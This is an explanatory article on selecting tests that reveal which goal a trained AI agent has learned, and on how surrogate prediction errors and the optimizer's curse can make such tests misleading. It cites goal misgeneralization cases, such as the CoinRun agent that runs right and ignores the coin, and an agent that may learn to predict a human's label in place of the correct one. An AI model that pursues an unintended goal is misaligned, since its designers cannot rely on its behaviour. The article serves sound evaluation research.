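# How choosing tests by predicted disagreement between goals selects for prediction error

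## How predicted behavior is used to choose a test

Choosing tests by predicted disagreement is a method for finding out which goal a trained agent has. An agent here is an AI system that acts in an environment, such as a program that steers a character through a maze. Most agents in this literature learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system so that its actions collect more of a numerical reward. An agent can collect the full training reward and still have learned a goal its designers didn't intend. To find out which goal it learned, a researcher lists several candidates, predicts how an agent with each goal would act in many new situations, and runs the agent in the situation where the predictions differ most. The predictions usually come from approximations that take little computation, and choosing the largest predicted difference tends to select for errors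 in those approximations.

### Why past behavior leaves the goal open

If an agent trained in a room with a green door on the left and a gray door on the right, and always went to the green door, its behavior fits both "go to green" and "go left". Each is a goal hypothesis, a candidate for what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers often write a goal hypothesis as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to every state or action. More runs in the same room would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict the same action there. The researcher needs a test, a state or environment in which to place the agent and observe its behavior, where the hypotheses predict different actions, such as the same room with the green door moved to the right.

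Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents like this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. A second agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so color influenced its choice more than shape did.

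The CoinRun result was still ambiguous because the coin had always been next to the end wall, so "move to the wall" explained the runs as well as "move right" did. The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The researchers found this test by thinking about the two hypotheses, and the method described below automates this kind of search.

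The problem also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from always-correct labels to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they predict different labels for adversarial code.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behavior, have studied how much of this ambiguity can be removed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set one part of it aside as harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to every state, changes no choice in any environment, so no test can detect the change, and none needs to. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, which arises because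 the environments tried so far do not separate the rewards. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y when that adds no steps. A researcher can tell which is true by rearranging the walls. If the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y has value to it.

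*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if the agent's choices contain a particular, known form of randomness.

### From predictions to a choice of test

The procedure is a loop.

1. List the goal hypotheses and give each a prior probability. In the example, "go to green" and "go left" get 0.5 each.
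2. For every goal and every candidate test, predict the probability of each action.
3. Score each candidate test by its predicted disagreement, meaning how far apart the predictions for the different goals are.
4. Run the test with the highest score and record what the agent does.
5. Update the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, and go back to the scoring with the new probabilities.

The same loop works when the agent is a person. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers how to choose mazes for an expert.

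The predictions are probabilities because real agents do not always take their best action. A common model, which Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use, is the Boltzmann-rational policy. For an agent with goal g in test x, the probability of action a is

p(a | g, x) = exp(β Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(x, a) is the total future reward, as goal g counts it, that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action: at zero it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. If the preferred door is worth 1 more than the other and β is 2.2, the agent takes the preferred door 90 percent of the time.

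One way to score a test is the distance between two predicted action distributions. The total variation distance is

D(x) = ½ Σ | p(a | g₁, x) − p(a | g₂, x) |,

with the sum over actions. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when the two goals never lead to the same action. With more than two goals, one can average D over all pairs.

The other common score is the expected information gain about the goal:

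EIG(x) = Σ p(g) Σ p(a | g, x) log [ p(a | g, x) / p(a | x) ].

The outer sum runs over goals and the inner one over actions, and p(a | x) is the average prediction over all goals, weighted by their current probabilities. The score is high when the predictions for individual goals are sharp and differ from this average. The ratio can also be written as p(g | a, x) / p(g), the probability of the goal after the observation divided by its probability before, so the score also measures how much the researcher should expect the test to change the current belief. With base-2 logarithms the score is in bits, and a test that is certain to reveal which of two equally likely goals is right scores 1 bit.

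For three versions of the room, the numbers are:

| Room | P(left) under "go to green" | P(left) under "go left" | Distance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green door left, gray door right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Gray door left, green door right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Green doors on both sides | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 bits |

Both scores choose the room with the doors swapped. Suppose the agent goes right. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "go to green" becomes 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. A second run with the same result raises it to about 0.99. Langosco and colleagues write the same rule with the probability of a whole trajectory in place of that of a single action.

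The scores diverge when one goal is much more probable than the other. If "go left" has probability 0.99, the swapped room keeps its distance of 0.8, but its expected information gain drops to about 0.025 bits because there is little left to learn. While both goals are still possible, any real difference in their predictions provides some expected information. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the information a researcher can expect from observing an expert in a state where two contradictory hypotheses imply different action distributions.

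Scoring tests by the unpredictability of the agent's action looks simpler but fails badly. In a room with two gray doors, one straight ahead and one straight behind, the agent is equally likely to choose either door under both goals. Its action is as unpredictable as in the swapped room (1 bit of entropy in each), but observing it gives no information about the goal. Bajgar and colleagues found this problem in a 6-by-6 gridworld that contained a "jail", a square that no action leads out of. All actions there are equally good under any reward, so the simulated expert acted at random. A baseline that scored starting points by action entropy chose only the jail for demonstrations. Expected information gain discounts the agent's own randomness, and it outperformed both this baseline and random choice in the two kinds of gridworld they tested.

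Selecting tests by information gain has a weakness early on. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous range of rewards and a score that depends on the unknown true reward, so the current estimate has to be used instead. At the start, that estimate is too poor to guide the selection. The algorithm therefore cycles through all available environments before it begins selecting by information gain. With this precaution, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

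### What a prediction costs

The second step of the loop, prediction, takes the most computation. A reference prediction is the behavior that a full computation, either exact planning or complete training, would predict for a goal in a given test. In small worlds, this takes little computation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It computes the optimal policy with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and measures how far the model's actions depart from that policy.

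Even an exact planner predicts the behavior of an idealized agent. The model in that study chose worse actions as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability and provide no evidence about the goal. An agent that aims for green but cannot find its way to the right-hand door looks like one that does not care about green.

Predicting an agent's behavior from a hypothesis about its goal also requires an assumption about what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that picks one of two treatments to maximize a known utility, and considers two internal models the AI might have of how blood pressure affects the outcome. Both models fit every observation from the original setting. But once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure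 at a fixed level, one treatment has the higher expected utility under the first model (0.8 to 0.2), and the other treatment does under the second (0.8 to 0.4).

The larger obstacle in practice is the number of predictions. With 10 goal hypotheses and 10,000 candidate tests, the scoring step needs 100,000 reference predictions. If each takes one minute of planning, choosing a single test takes about 69 days of computation. Where no exact planner exists, each prediction may need a training run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained their agents for 3 million steps per stage in 8-by-8 mazes. At that length, 100,000 runs would take 300 billion steps. Langosco and colleagues considered defining the probability of a behavior by training an agent on each reward, but noted that this is intractable in practice. Amin and Singh also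 could not compute their best next environment exactly, so they searched over sampled environments and rewards.

Some computation can be saved without making the predictions less accurate. If the tests differ only in where the agent starts, as in the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, solving the environment once covers every starting point. Moving a door or a wall, however, creates a new planning problem. One could also train a single agent per goal, ten training runs in all, and run each agent in all 10,000 tests. But those agents would then encounter rooms unlike any they had trained in, and they could go wrong there just as the agent under test could.

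Such a stand-in is called a surrogate. It approximates how an agent with a given goal would act, using little computation. Other examples are a shallow planner and a neural network fitted to a small sample of reference predictions. Here q(a | g, x) denotes the surrogate's prediction, and p(a | g, x) still denotes the reference prediction. The predicted disagreement of a test is the distance D computed from q, and its true disagreement is the same distance computed from p. The researcher wants to rank tests by true disagreement but only has enough computation to rank them by predicted disagreement.

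Brown and Young offer a rare measurement of how well a predictor that needs little compute can forecast an agent's behavior. Their predictor is related to the surrogates discussed here but starts from an agent's training history instead of a goal hypothesis. They trained 298 agents to seek colored shapes and recorded which of two objects each agent went to in 276 kinds of test maze. The predictor has 57 fitted numbers, shared across all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. It came closer to the observed choice frequencies than uniform guessing and several simplified variants did. When fitted on agents with one training stage, it also generalized to agents with two. Brown and Young describe the predictions as "not perfect".

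### Surrogate error and the agent's own randomness

Surrogate error is the difference between a surrogate's prediction and the reference prediction. It should be more likely in off-distribution states, which are unlike the states the surrogate was trained on. A test that separates two goals will often be off-distribution, because both goals led to the same behavior in the familiar states.

Surrogate error can make predicted disagreement too low or too high. Suppose the surrogate for "go to green" was trained only on rooms with the green door on the left. In the swapped room it may still give "left" a probability of 0.9, where exact planning gives 0.1. Predicted disagreement is then 0 and true disagreement is 0.8, so the researcher overlooks the best test available. Suppose instead that the original room has a mirror on the back wall. The mirror has no effect on exact planning, which gives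 "left" 0.9 under both goals. The surrogate for "go to green" was not trained on any rooms with mirrors and gives 0.2, while the surrogate for "go left" still gives 0.9. Predicted disagreement is then 0.7 and true disagreement is 0.

Surrogate error is an error in the researcher's calculation, so it differs from the 10 percent of runs in which the agent takes the wrong door. The reference prediction already includes those slips, both scores allow for them, and repeating the test averages them out. Repetition makes the effect of surrogate error worse. If the agent goes left in the mirror room and the researcher updates using the surrogates' numbers, the probability of "go to green" falls from 0.5 to 0.18, although the observation carries no information about the goal. After five such runs in a row, the odds are more than 1,800 to 1 in favor of "go left". Expected information gain does not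 protect against this, because the formula treats each q(a | g, x) as the true behavior of an agent with that goal.

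## Why the largest predicted disagreement is often an error

Surrogate error makes the predicted disagreement too high in some rooms and too low in others. A researcher who runs the test with the highest predicted disagreement passes over the rooms where it is too low, and so picks one where it is too high more often than chance would suggest.

### Splitting the predicted gap

In a room with two doors, let t(x) be the true gap: the reference probability of "left" under the first goal minus the reference probability of "left" under the second. Let d(x) be the predicted gap, the same difference computed from the surrogates. Each surrogate's prediction equals the reference prediction plus an error, e₁(x) for the first goal and e₂(x) for the second. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

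d(x) = t(x) + e₁(x) − e₂(x).

In the mirror room, t is 0, the surrogate for "go to green" has an error of −0.7, and the surrogate for "go left" has none, so d is −0.7. The predicted disagreement D from the previous section is the absolute value of d.

Only the difference between the two errors affects the predicted gap. If the mirror had caused the same error in both surrogates, so that both gave "left" a probability of 0.2, the predicted gap would have been 0, which is correct. If the two errors are unrelated and equally large on average, their difference has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either one. Searching many rooms for a large d finds both rooms with a large t and rooms with a large e₁ − e₂, and d alone does not distinguish them.

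### Errors that average zero

Suppose that if the surrogates were trained many times, the predicted gap for each room would be right on average. The predicted gap is then unbiased for any room chosen in advance, but it tends to be too high for a room chosen because its predicted gap is the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The optimizer's curse is that the recommended option tends to have been overestimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

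The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let x* be the room with the highest predicted gap and x° the room with the highest true gap. Then

d(x*) − t(x*) ≥ d(x*) − t(x°) ≥ d(x°) − t(x°).

The first inequality holds because no room has a larger true gap than x°, and the second because no room has a larger predicted gap than x*. The expression on the right averages zero because x° depends only on the true gaps, not on the errors. The overestimate on the left therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors sometimes change which room comes first.

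The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are and how much they really differ. If the true values are all equal and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this. In their *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. At a spacing of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At a spacing of 3, the overestimate is 0.07 and the analyst is right 98 percent of the time. (The original paper had printed 0.22 for the spacing of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

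A search for tests is often near the unfavorable end of this range, because in most rooms a capable agent would do much the same thing under either goal. Most true gaps are therefore near zero, and prediction errors determine how those rooms rank.

Errors that all tests share do less damage. In Smith and Winkler's example, an analyst chooses between two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the analyst picks an overestimated option. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. For the same reason, a pair of surrogates that overstates the gap by 0.1 in every room still ranks the rooms correctly.

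### Absolute gaps start too high

The proof assumed unbiased estimates. Estimates of the signed gap can be unbiased, but researchers usually score tests by the absolute gap, because it doesn't matter which of the two goals predicts "left". Errors that average zero in the signed gap raise the estimated absolute gap on average, even before any test is selected.

In the room with two gray doors, the reference probability of each door is 0.5 under both goals, so the true disagreement is 0. Suppose each surrogate is wrong by 0.4, up or down with equal probability and independently of the other. Half the time, both err in the same direction and the predicted disagreement is 0. The other half, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the predicted disagreement is 0.8. The average predicted disagreement is therefore 0.4. Expected information gain is also inflated, averaging 0.27 bits when its true value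 is 0.

If the true gap is zero and the error in the predicted gap is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the absolute predicted gap averages 0.80s. Noise barely raises this average once the true gap is about three times s. When tests are scored by the absolute gap, noise therefore raises the scores of useless tests much more than those of good ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The squared gap, another possible score, averages t² + s² for any true gap t.

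This is an instance of the optimizer's curse. The absolute value of d is the larger of d and −d, so taking it means choosing between two options whose errors are exact opposites. Smith and Winkler point out that negatively correlated errors should increase the disappointment, and here it is 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for two options with independent errors. Taking absolute values also doubles the number of options, so N tests scored by absolute gap behave like 2N tests scored by signed gap.

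### How the overestimate grows with the number of tests

Cheap surrogates let a researcher score a very large number of tests. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a preprint from August 2026 on the use of surrogates in chemistry and machine learning, prove bounds on what this costs. Their upper bound covers errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When N candidates compete, the expected over-prediction at the selected one (counting an under-prediction as zero) is at most

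σ √(2 ln(N + 1)).

The over-prediction at the selected candidate cannot exceed the largest error in the pool, and a standard result bounds the average value of that largest error given the number of candidates. This bound holds however the errors depend on one another.

For the lower bound, Ma and Zhao construct a case in which all true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal. The selected candidate is then simply the one with the largest error. The expected over-prediction is at least

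(1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N),

where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. Both bounds grow in proportion to the square root of ln N for large N. In units of σ they come to the following, with the exact average for the equal-values case in between:

| Candidates | Lower bound | Average if all true values are equal | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 2.19 |
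| 100 | 1.47 | 2.51 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Searching a million tests instead of a thousand adds only about 1.6 standard deviations of error. A wide search would therefore be fairly safe if the surrogates were equally accurate everywhere and their errors were small compared with the true gaps.

Ma and Zhao show that predictions can account for nearly all the variance in the true values even when the candidate with the highest prediction is one of the worst. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and every prediction is exact except one, which gives a worthless candidate 1.1. The predictions account for 99.5 percent of the variance, but a search for the highest prediction selects the worthless candidate.

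If a share p of candidates have predictions that are too high by more than some tolerance, the probability that the one selected from N candidates has such an error can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 percent, this maximum is 63 percent for 100 candidates and nearly 100 percent for 1,000.

These are worst cases, and experiments in the preprint show that wider searches sometimes do less harm. Ma and Zhao used three design problems where they knew the true value of every candidate: two sets of training settings for machine-learning models, and a benchmark of 15,625 neural-network architectures. On one of the sets of training settings, random forests and nearest-neighbor models over-predicted up to a third of the candidates, yet the failure rate at the selected candidate fell to zero as the pool grew. Ten linear models fitted the same way had error rates between 28 and 33 percent on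 random candidates. On candidates selected from large pools, four of them failed almost every time, five failed less than 1 percent of the time, and one failed 13 percent of the time.

The models differed in where their errors lay, which matters because an error affects the selection only when the candidate's prediction is near the top of the ranking. Random forests and nearest-neighbor models predict averages of values in their training data, so they cannot predict anything above the highest of those values. A linear model can extrapolate without limit. A surrogate that outputs action probabilities also has a ceiling, because no gap between two probabilities can exceed 1. This gives limited protection, since two surrogates that are confidently wrong in opposite directions in an unfamiliar room get close to that ceiling.

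### A few badly predicted states are enough

The calculations so far have assumed errors of similar size in every test. Off-distribution states break that assumption and make the problem much worse. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 states, measuring each gap as a difference in log-odds to avoid the ceiling at 1. True gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in all states. The gap error has a standard deviation of 0.2 in 990 familiar states and 3 in the other 10, which are off-distribution. All variables are normal and independent, and the researcher picks the state with the highest signed predicted gap.

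| | Familiar states | Off-distribution states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 990 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of gap error | 0.2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of predicted gap | 1.02 | 3.16 |
| Highest predicted gap, on average | 3.30 | 4.87 |
| Expected true gap in that state | 3.18 | 0.49 |

The third row is the square root of the summed variances of the true gap and the error, for example √(1 + 9) = 3.16. The fourth row is the third multiplied by the expected maximum of the standard normal draws, which is 3.24 for 990 draws and 1.54 for 10. The last row uses a formula derived below.

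Only 1 percent of the states are off-distribution, but one of them has the highest predicted gap in about 79 percent of such searches. The selected state's true gap averages about 1.1, compared with about 3.2 for the familiar state with the highest predicted gap. The problem is worse when states are ranked by absolute predicted gap, because an off-distribution state then ranks first about 95 percent of the time. The top-ranked off-distribution state has an average absolute true gap of about 0.9, barely more than the 0.8 of a state picked at random.

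The researcher would have little warning from overall accuracy. Across all 1,000 states, predicted and true gaps have a correlation of 0.94.

The number of badly predicted states also matters. If only one of 1,000 states is badly predicted, it has the largest predicted disagreement about 15 percent of the time. If 100 are, the largest disagreement almost always comes from one of them. A researcher who generates more and more unusual rooms to find a decisive test is adding badly predicted states.

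### Shrinking the predictions

A large predicted gap has two possible explanations, a large true gap or a large error, and Bayes' rule weighs them. Let the true gap have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², and let the predicted gap equal the true gap plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance s(x)², which may differ from state to state. The probability density of a true gap t, given a predicted gap d, is then proportional to

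exp( −t² / 2τ² − (d − t)² / 2s(x)² ).

The exponent is quadratic in t, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives t/τ² = (d − t)/s(x)², and therefore

E[t | d] = d × τ² / (τ² + s(x)²).

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It is close to 1 where the surrogates are accurate and close to 0 where their errors are much larger than typical true gaps. In the example it is 1/1.04 = 0.96 for familiar states and 1/10 = 0.10 for off-distribution ones. Shrinkage reduces the familiar state's predicted gap from 3.30 to 3.18 and the off-distribution state's from 4.87 to 0.49, which reverses their ranking. An off-distribution state would need a predicted gap of about 32, ten standard deviations above the mean, to rank first.

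Smith and Winkler recommend the general version of this correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism." The analyst computes the expected true value of every option given the estimates, then chooses the option with the highest. Options chosen this way do not disappoint on average, because each expected value already takes into account everything the analyst has computed, and the choice depends on nothing else.

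This guarantee holds only if the distributions are right, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get them. The typical size of true gaps, τ, can reasonably be estimated from familiar states. The spread of predicted gaps there reflects both true gaps and errors, and a modest number of reference predictions for the same states shows how large the errors are. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates such a spread from the whole set of options at once. Smith and Winkler used it, as did an independent paper from about the same time, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's authors.

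The error size s(x) is much harder to obtain, because the researcher needs it for each state separately. Averaged over all 1,000 states in the example, the error variance is 0.13. Using this single value everywhere multiplies every predicted gap by 0.89, so the order stays the same and the off-distribution state still ranks first. Reference predictions for familiar states do not help either, since they do not measure errors elsewhere. The researcher needs some signal that the surrogates are unreliable in a particular state, such as the state's distance from the training data or the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

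The signal doesn't need to be precise. In the example, the ranking reverses once the researcher assumes an off-distribution error above about 0.73, and the actual error is 3. A researcher who underestimates it by a factor of four would still usually pick the familiar state.

### Wasted tests and misleading tests

In the two-group example, the selected state tends to have a small true gap, so the agent behaves much the same whichever goal it has. At best, the researcher has wasted a run. The greater danger is in the next step of the loop, where the surrogates used to choose the test are also used to interpret its result.

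Suppose that in some unusual room exact planning gives "left" a probability of 0.95 under both goals. The surrogate for the false goal also gives "left" 0.95, but the surrogate for the agent's true goal wrongly gives "right" 0.95 and "left" 0.05. When the agent goes left, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the false goal by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Starting from even odds, the probability of the true goal drops to 0.05.

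The scoring rule favors this kind of room. Two confident, opposite predictions give an expected information gain of 0.71 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the swapped room, which actually separates the goals.

If the faulty surrogate had belonged to the false goal instead, the same observation would have moved the odds 19 to 1 toward the true goal. The researcher would have reached the right conclusion without any real evidence for it. Averaged over the agent's own randomness, the log-odds of the true goal change by

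Σ p(a) log [ q_true(a) / q_false(a) ],

where p is how the agent actually behaves and the two q's are the surrogate predictions for the true and the false goal. The sum is positive when the true goal's surrogate is closer to the agent's behavior than its rival is, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. The true gap does not appear in this expression. The updates reward the goal with the better surrogate in the chosen rooms, which need not be the goal that the agent has.

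Repeating the same faulty test never corrects the error, but mixing in enough accurate tests can. Suppose some tests are faulty like the 19-to-1 room, and the rest are like the swapped room, with accurate predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. Each accurate test adds 1.76 to the log-odds of the true goal on average, and each faulty one subtracts 2.65. The evidence therefore favors the true goal in the long run if fewer than about 40 percent of the tests are faulty in this way, and choosing tests by predicted disagreement raises that percentage.

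### Experiments chosen with the wrong model

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses describes the data correctly. A set of goal hypotheses with faulty surrogates is misspecified in this sense, because even the true goal is paired with wrong predictions. Several groups have simulated what happens when a misspecified model is used to choose the experiments that supply its data. They infer curves, preferences or the positions of signal sources, and most of them judge the outcome by how well the fitted model predicts new data. Their results are therefore analogies for inferring goals, some closer than others.

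*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared adaptive measurements, chosen by expected information gain, with measurements at random points. The true relationship was a quadratic curve. Both methods ended up equally accurate when the model could represent a quadratic, though the adaptive method got there faster. When the model allowed only straight lines, the adaptive method was less accurate than random choice after 100 measurements, averaged over 1,000 simulated experiments. Its disadvantage was larger when the model was more wrong.

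The second simulation is closer to goal inference because it infers what someone values from their choices. A simulated person accepts or rejects gambles, and the experimenter picks the next gamble from a list of 200. The model assumed that people maximize expected utility, but the simulated person followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Choosing gambles adaptively again did worse than choosing them at random. The model's assumption about how values lead to actions was wrong, which is also what happens when a surrogate fails.

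The damage in the straight-line result came from fitting a wrong model to unrepresentative points, so the result does not demonstrate the optimizer's curse. In linear models of this type, the choice of measurements does not depend on the data or on how wrong the model is, so the adaptive method would have chosen the same points if the model had been correct. Fitting a wrong model to such points is a further problem, in addition to the selection of errors described above.

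Wrong starting beliefs, or priors, are less harmful than wrong predictions. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied experiments on people in which the prior did not match the population. In one example, a test of ability assumes that people average 0. The question chosen as most informative yields much less information than predicted if they actually average 2, and much more if they average −2. Adaptive choice still found the right value of a parameter, such as one person's ability, faster than other methods did. But when the aim was to decide between rival models, a bad prior could lead to the wrong model, and adaptive choice made this worse.

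When the hypotheses are values of a parameter, each makes a fixed prediction and the true value's prediction is correct, so enough data will outweigh a bad prior. A whole model's prediction is an average over its possible parameter values, weighted by the prior, so a bad prior distorts even the true model's prediction. Goal hypotheses with surrogates have a similar problem, and it is worse in one respect. A model's average prediction changes as data clarify its parameters, but a surrogate that isn't retrained keeps making the same error.

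One remedy is to make the predictions less confident. In the 2022 study, Sloman and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the measurement noise assumed in the straight-line model from 100 to 1,000, and the disadvantage of adaptive choice disappeared. They then repeated the simulation with measurement points chosen under the old noise level, and the improvement was nearly the same. The higher assumed noise had helped by weakening the model's conclusions, and hardly at all by improving the choice of points.

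The same holds for the rooms. Pulling every prediction a third of the way toward 0.5 turns 0.95 into 0.8 and reduces the misleading evidence from 19:1 to 4:1. The order of the tests by predicted disagreement doesn't change, because every gap shrinks by a third. Accurate tests also become weaker, and the swapped room now provides odds of about 3.3:1 instead of 9:1.

Another option is to choose different tests. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a fitted model's error into a structural part S, which no data can remove, and an estimation part E, which comes from having limited data. The squared error is S² + E² + 2SE, so it is smaller when the two parts have opposite signs. Their rule starts from expected information gain, lowers the score of measurements that would make the sample less typical of the cases the model will later face, and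 favors measurements where the two errors are likely to offset each other. When models were misspecified, data chosen by this rule led to better predictions than data chosen by plain information gain or at random in all three of their simulations: fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources, and choosing times for blood samples in a drug study.

In the sound and drug simulations, the best-performing rule chose the least typical measurements of all the methods compared, so the results do not support simply choosing typical tests. For goal inference, typical tests also tend to separate the goals poorly.

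*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) changes the updating rule as well as the choice of tests. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can give less weight to observations far from the model's predictions, and uses the same loss function to score candidate experiments. In the paper's illustration, the experimenter has to find two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at chosen points. The standard method finds both when the data are clean, but when some measurements are corrupted, it explores poorly and fails to locate them. The modified method still finds both with the corrupted data.

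*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticizes as ad hoc the earlier methods that put such modified updates into the information-gain formula. It treats the choice of experiment as a max–min problem, where the experimenter seeks the design with the best worst-case result. It covers errors in the assumed data and errors in the inference together.

Discounting surprising observations works well for faulty sensors but would help little in the 19-to-1 room. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, averaging their surrogates' predictions gives "left" a probability of 0.5, so the agent's choice doesn't look surprising. One hypothesis predicted it confidently, and the data don't show that the other would have predicted it too if its surrogate had been accurate.

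## Choosing mazes that reveal a reward function

How much prediction error a search for tests can pick up depends on how it computes its predictions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, ICML 2024) describes two methods for choosing environments in which an expert's behavior should reveal its reward function. The expert corresponds to the agent under test. One method plans exactly in small mazes, and the other trains approximate policies in larger environments.

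### Hidden goals and lava

In the maze example, three squares are goals worth 1 each, and some others contain lava worth −1. The learner, the algorithm that infers the reward, does not know where the goals or the lava are. Future rewards lose 10 percent of their value with every step, so the expert takes the quickest safe route to a goal. In a fixed maze, the expert would go to the same goal every time, and the learner would never find the other two.

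The learner cannot move the goals or the lava, but it can add, move and remove obstacles. If it blocks the way to a goal it already knows, the expert has to walk to another one. The learner sees two runs in each maze before it designs the next.

### Regret as the score

Let V(π, R, T) be the total discounted reward that policy π collects in environment T if the true reward is R, and let V*(R, T) be the highest total that any policy could collect there. The Bayesian regret of a policy is its average shortfall, weighted by the learner's current belief P about the reward:

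BR(π, T) = Σ P(R) [ V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ].

The learner chooses the environment that solves

max_T min_π BR(π, T).

The inner minimum finds the best policy given the current belief, and the outer maximum finds the environment where the best policy has the largest expected loss. That loss is the maximin Bayesian regret.

The inner minimum has a simple form. A policy's total is linear in the reward, so its average total over all candidate rewards equals its total under the mean reward R̄. The best policy is therefore the one that is optimal for R̄, and the score of an environment becomes

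Σ P(R) V*(R, T) − V*(R̄, T).

Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. It is what the learner would gain on average by finding out the reward before acting.

For the rooms with doors, let "go to green" pay 1 for a green door and "go left" pay 1 for the left door, with even odds between them:

| Room | Average optimal total | Best total under the mean reward | Regret score | Distance between predictions |
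|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green door left, gray door right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gray door left, green door right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Green doors on both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The room with two green doors has zero regret, because going left satisfies both goals. It still gives some evidence of which goal an agent has, since the two doors are equally good only under "go to green". Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin regret is zero, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward is optimal in every available environment. That is enough for a learner that has to do the expert's job, but a researcher who wants to know which goal a trained agent has may need tests that score zero on regret.

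### Planning for every sampled reward

ED-BIRL, the method for small environments, combines this score with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, it samples reward functions from the current belief, finds the maze with the highest regret over that sample, records the expert's runs there and updates the belief. The update assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

To find the maze, the algorithm keeps a table of state values for each sampled reward and another for the mean reward. For each state in turn, it picks the available transitions that most increase the average value under the sampled rewards relative to the value under the mean reward. It then updates the tables and repeats until they stop changing. This state-by-state search may miss the best maze, but the converged tables contain the exact optimal values for every sampled reward in the maze it returns, so ED-BIRL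 has no surrogate error in the sense used here. Its scores can still be wrong because the sampled rewards represent the belief imperfectly.

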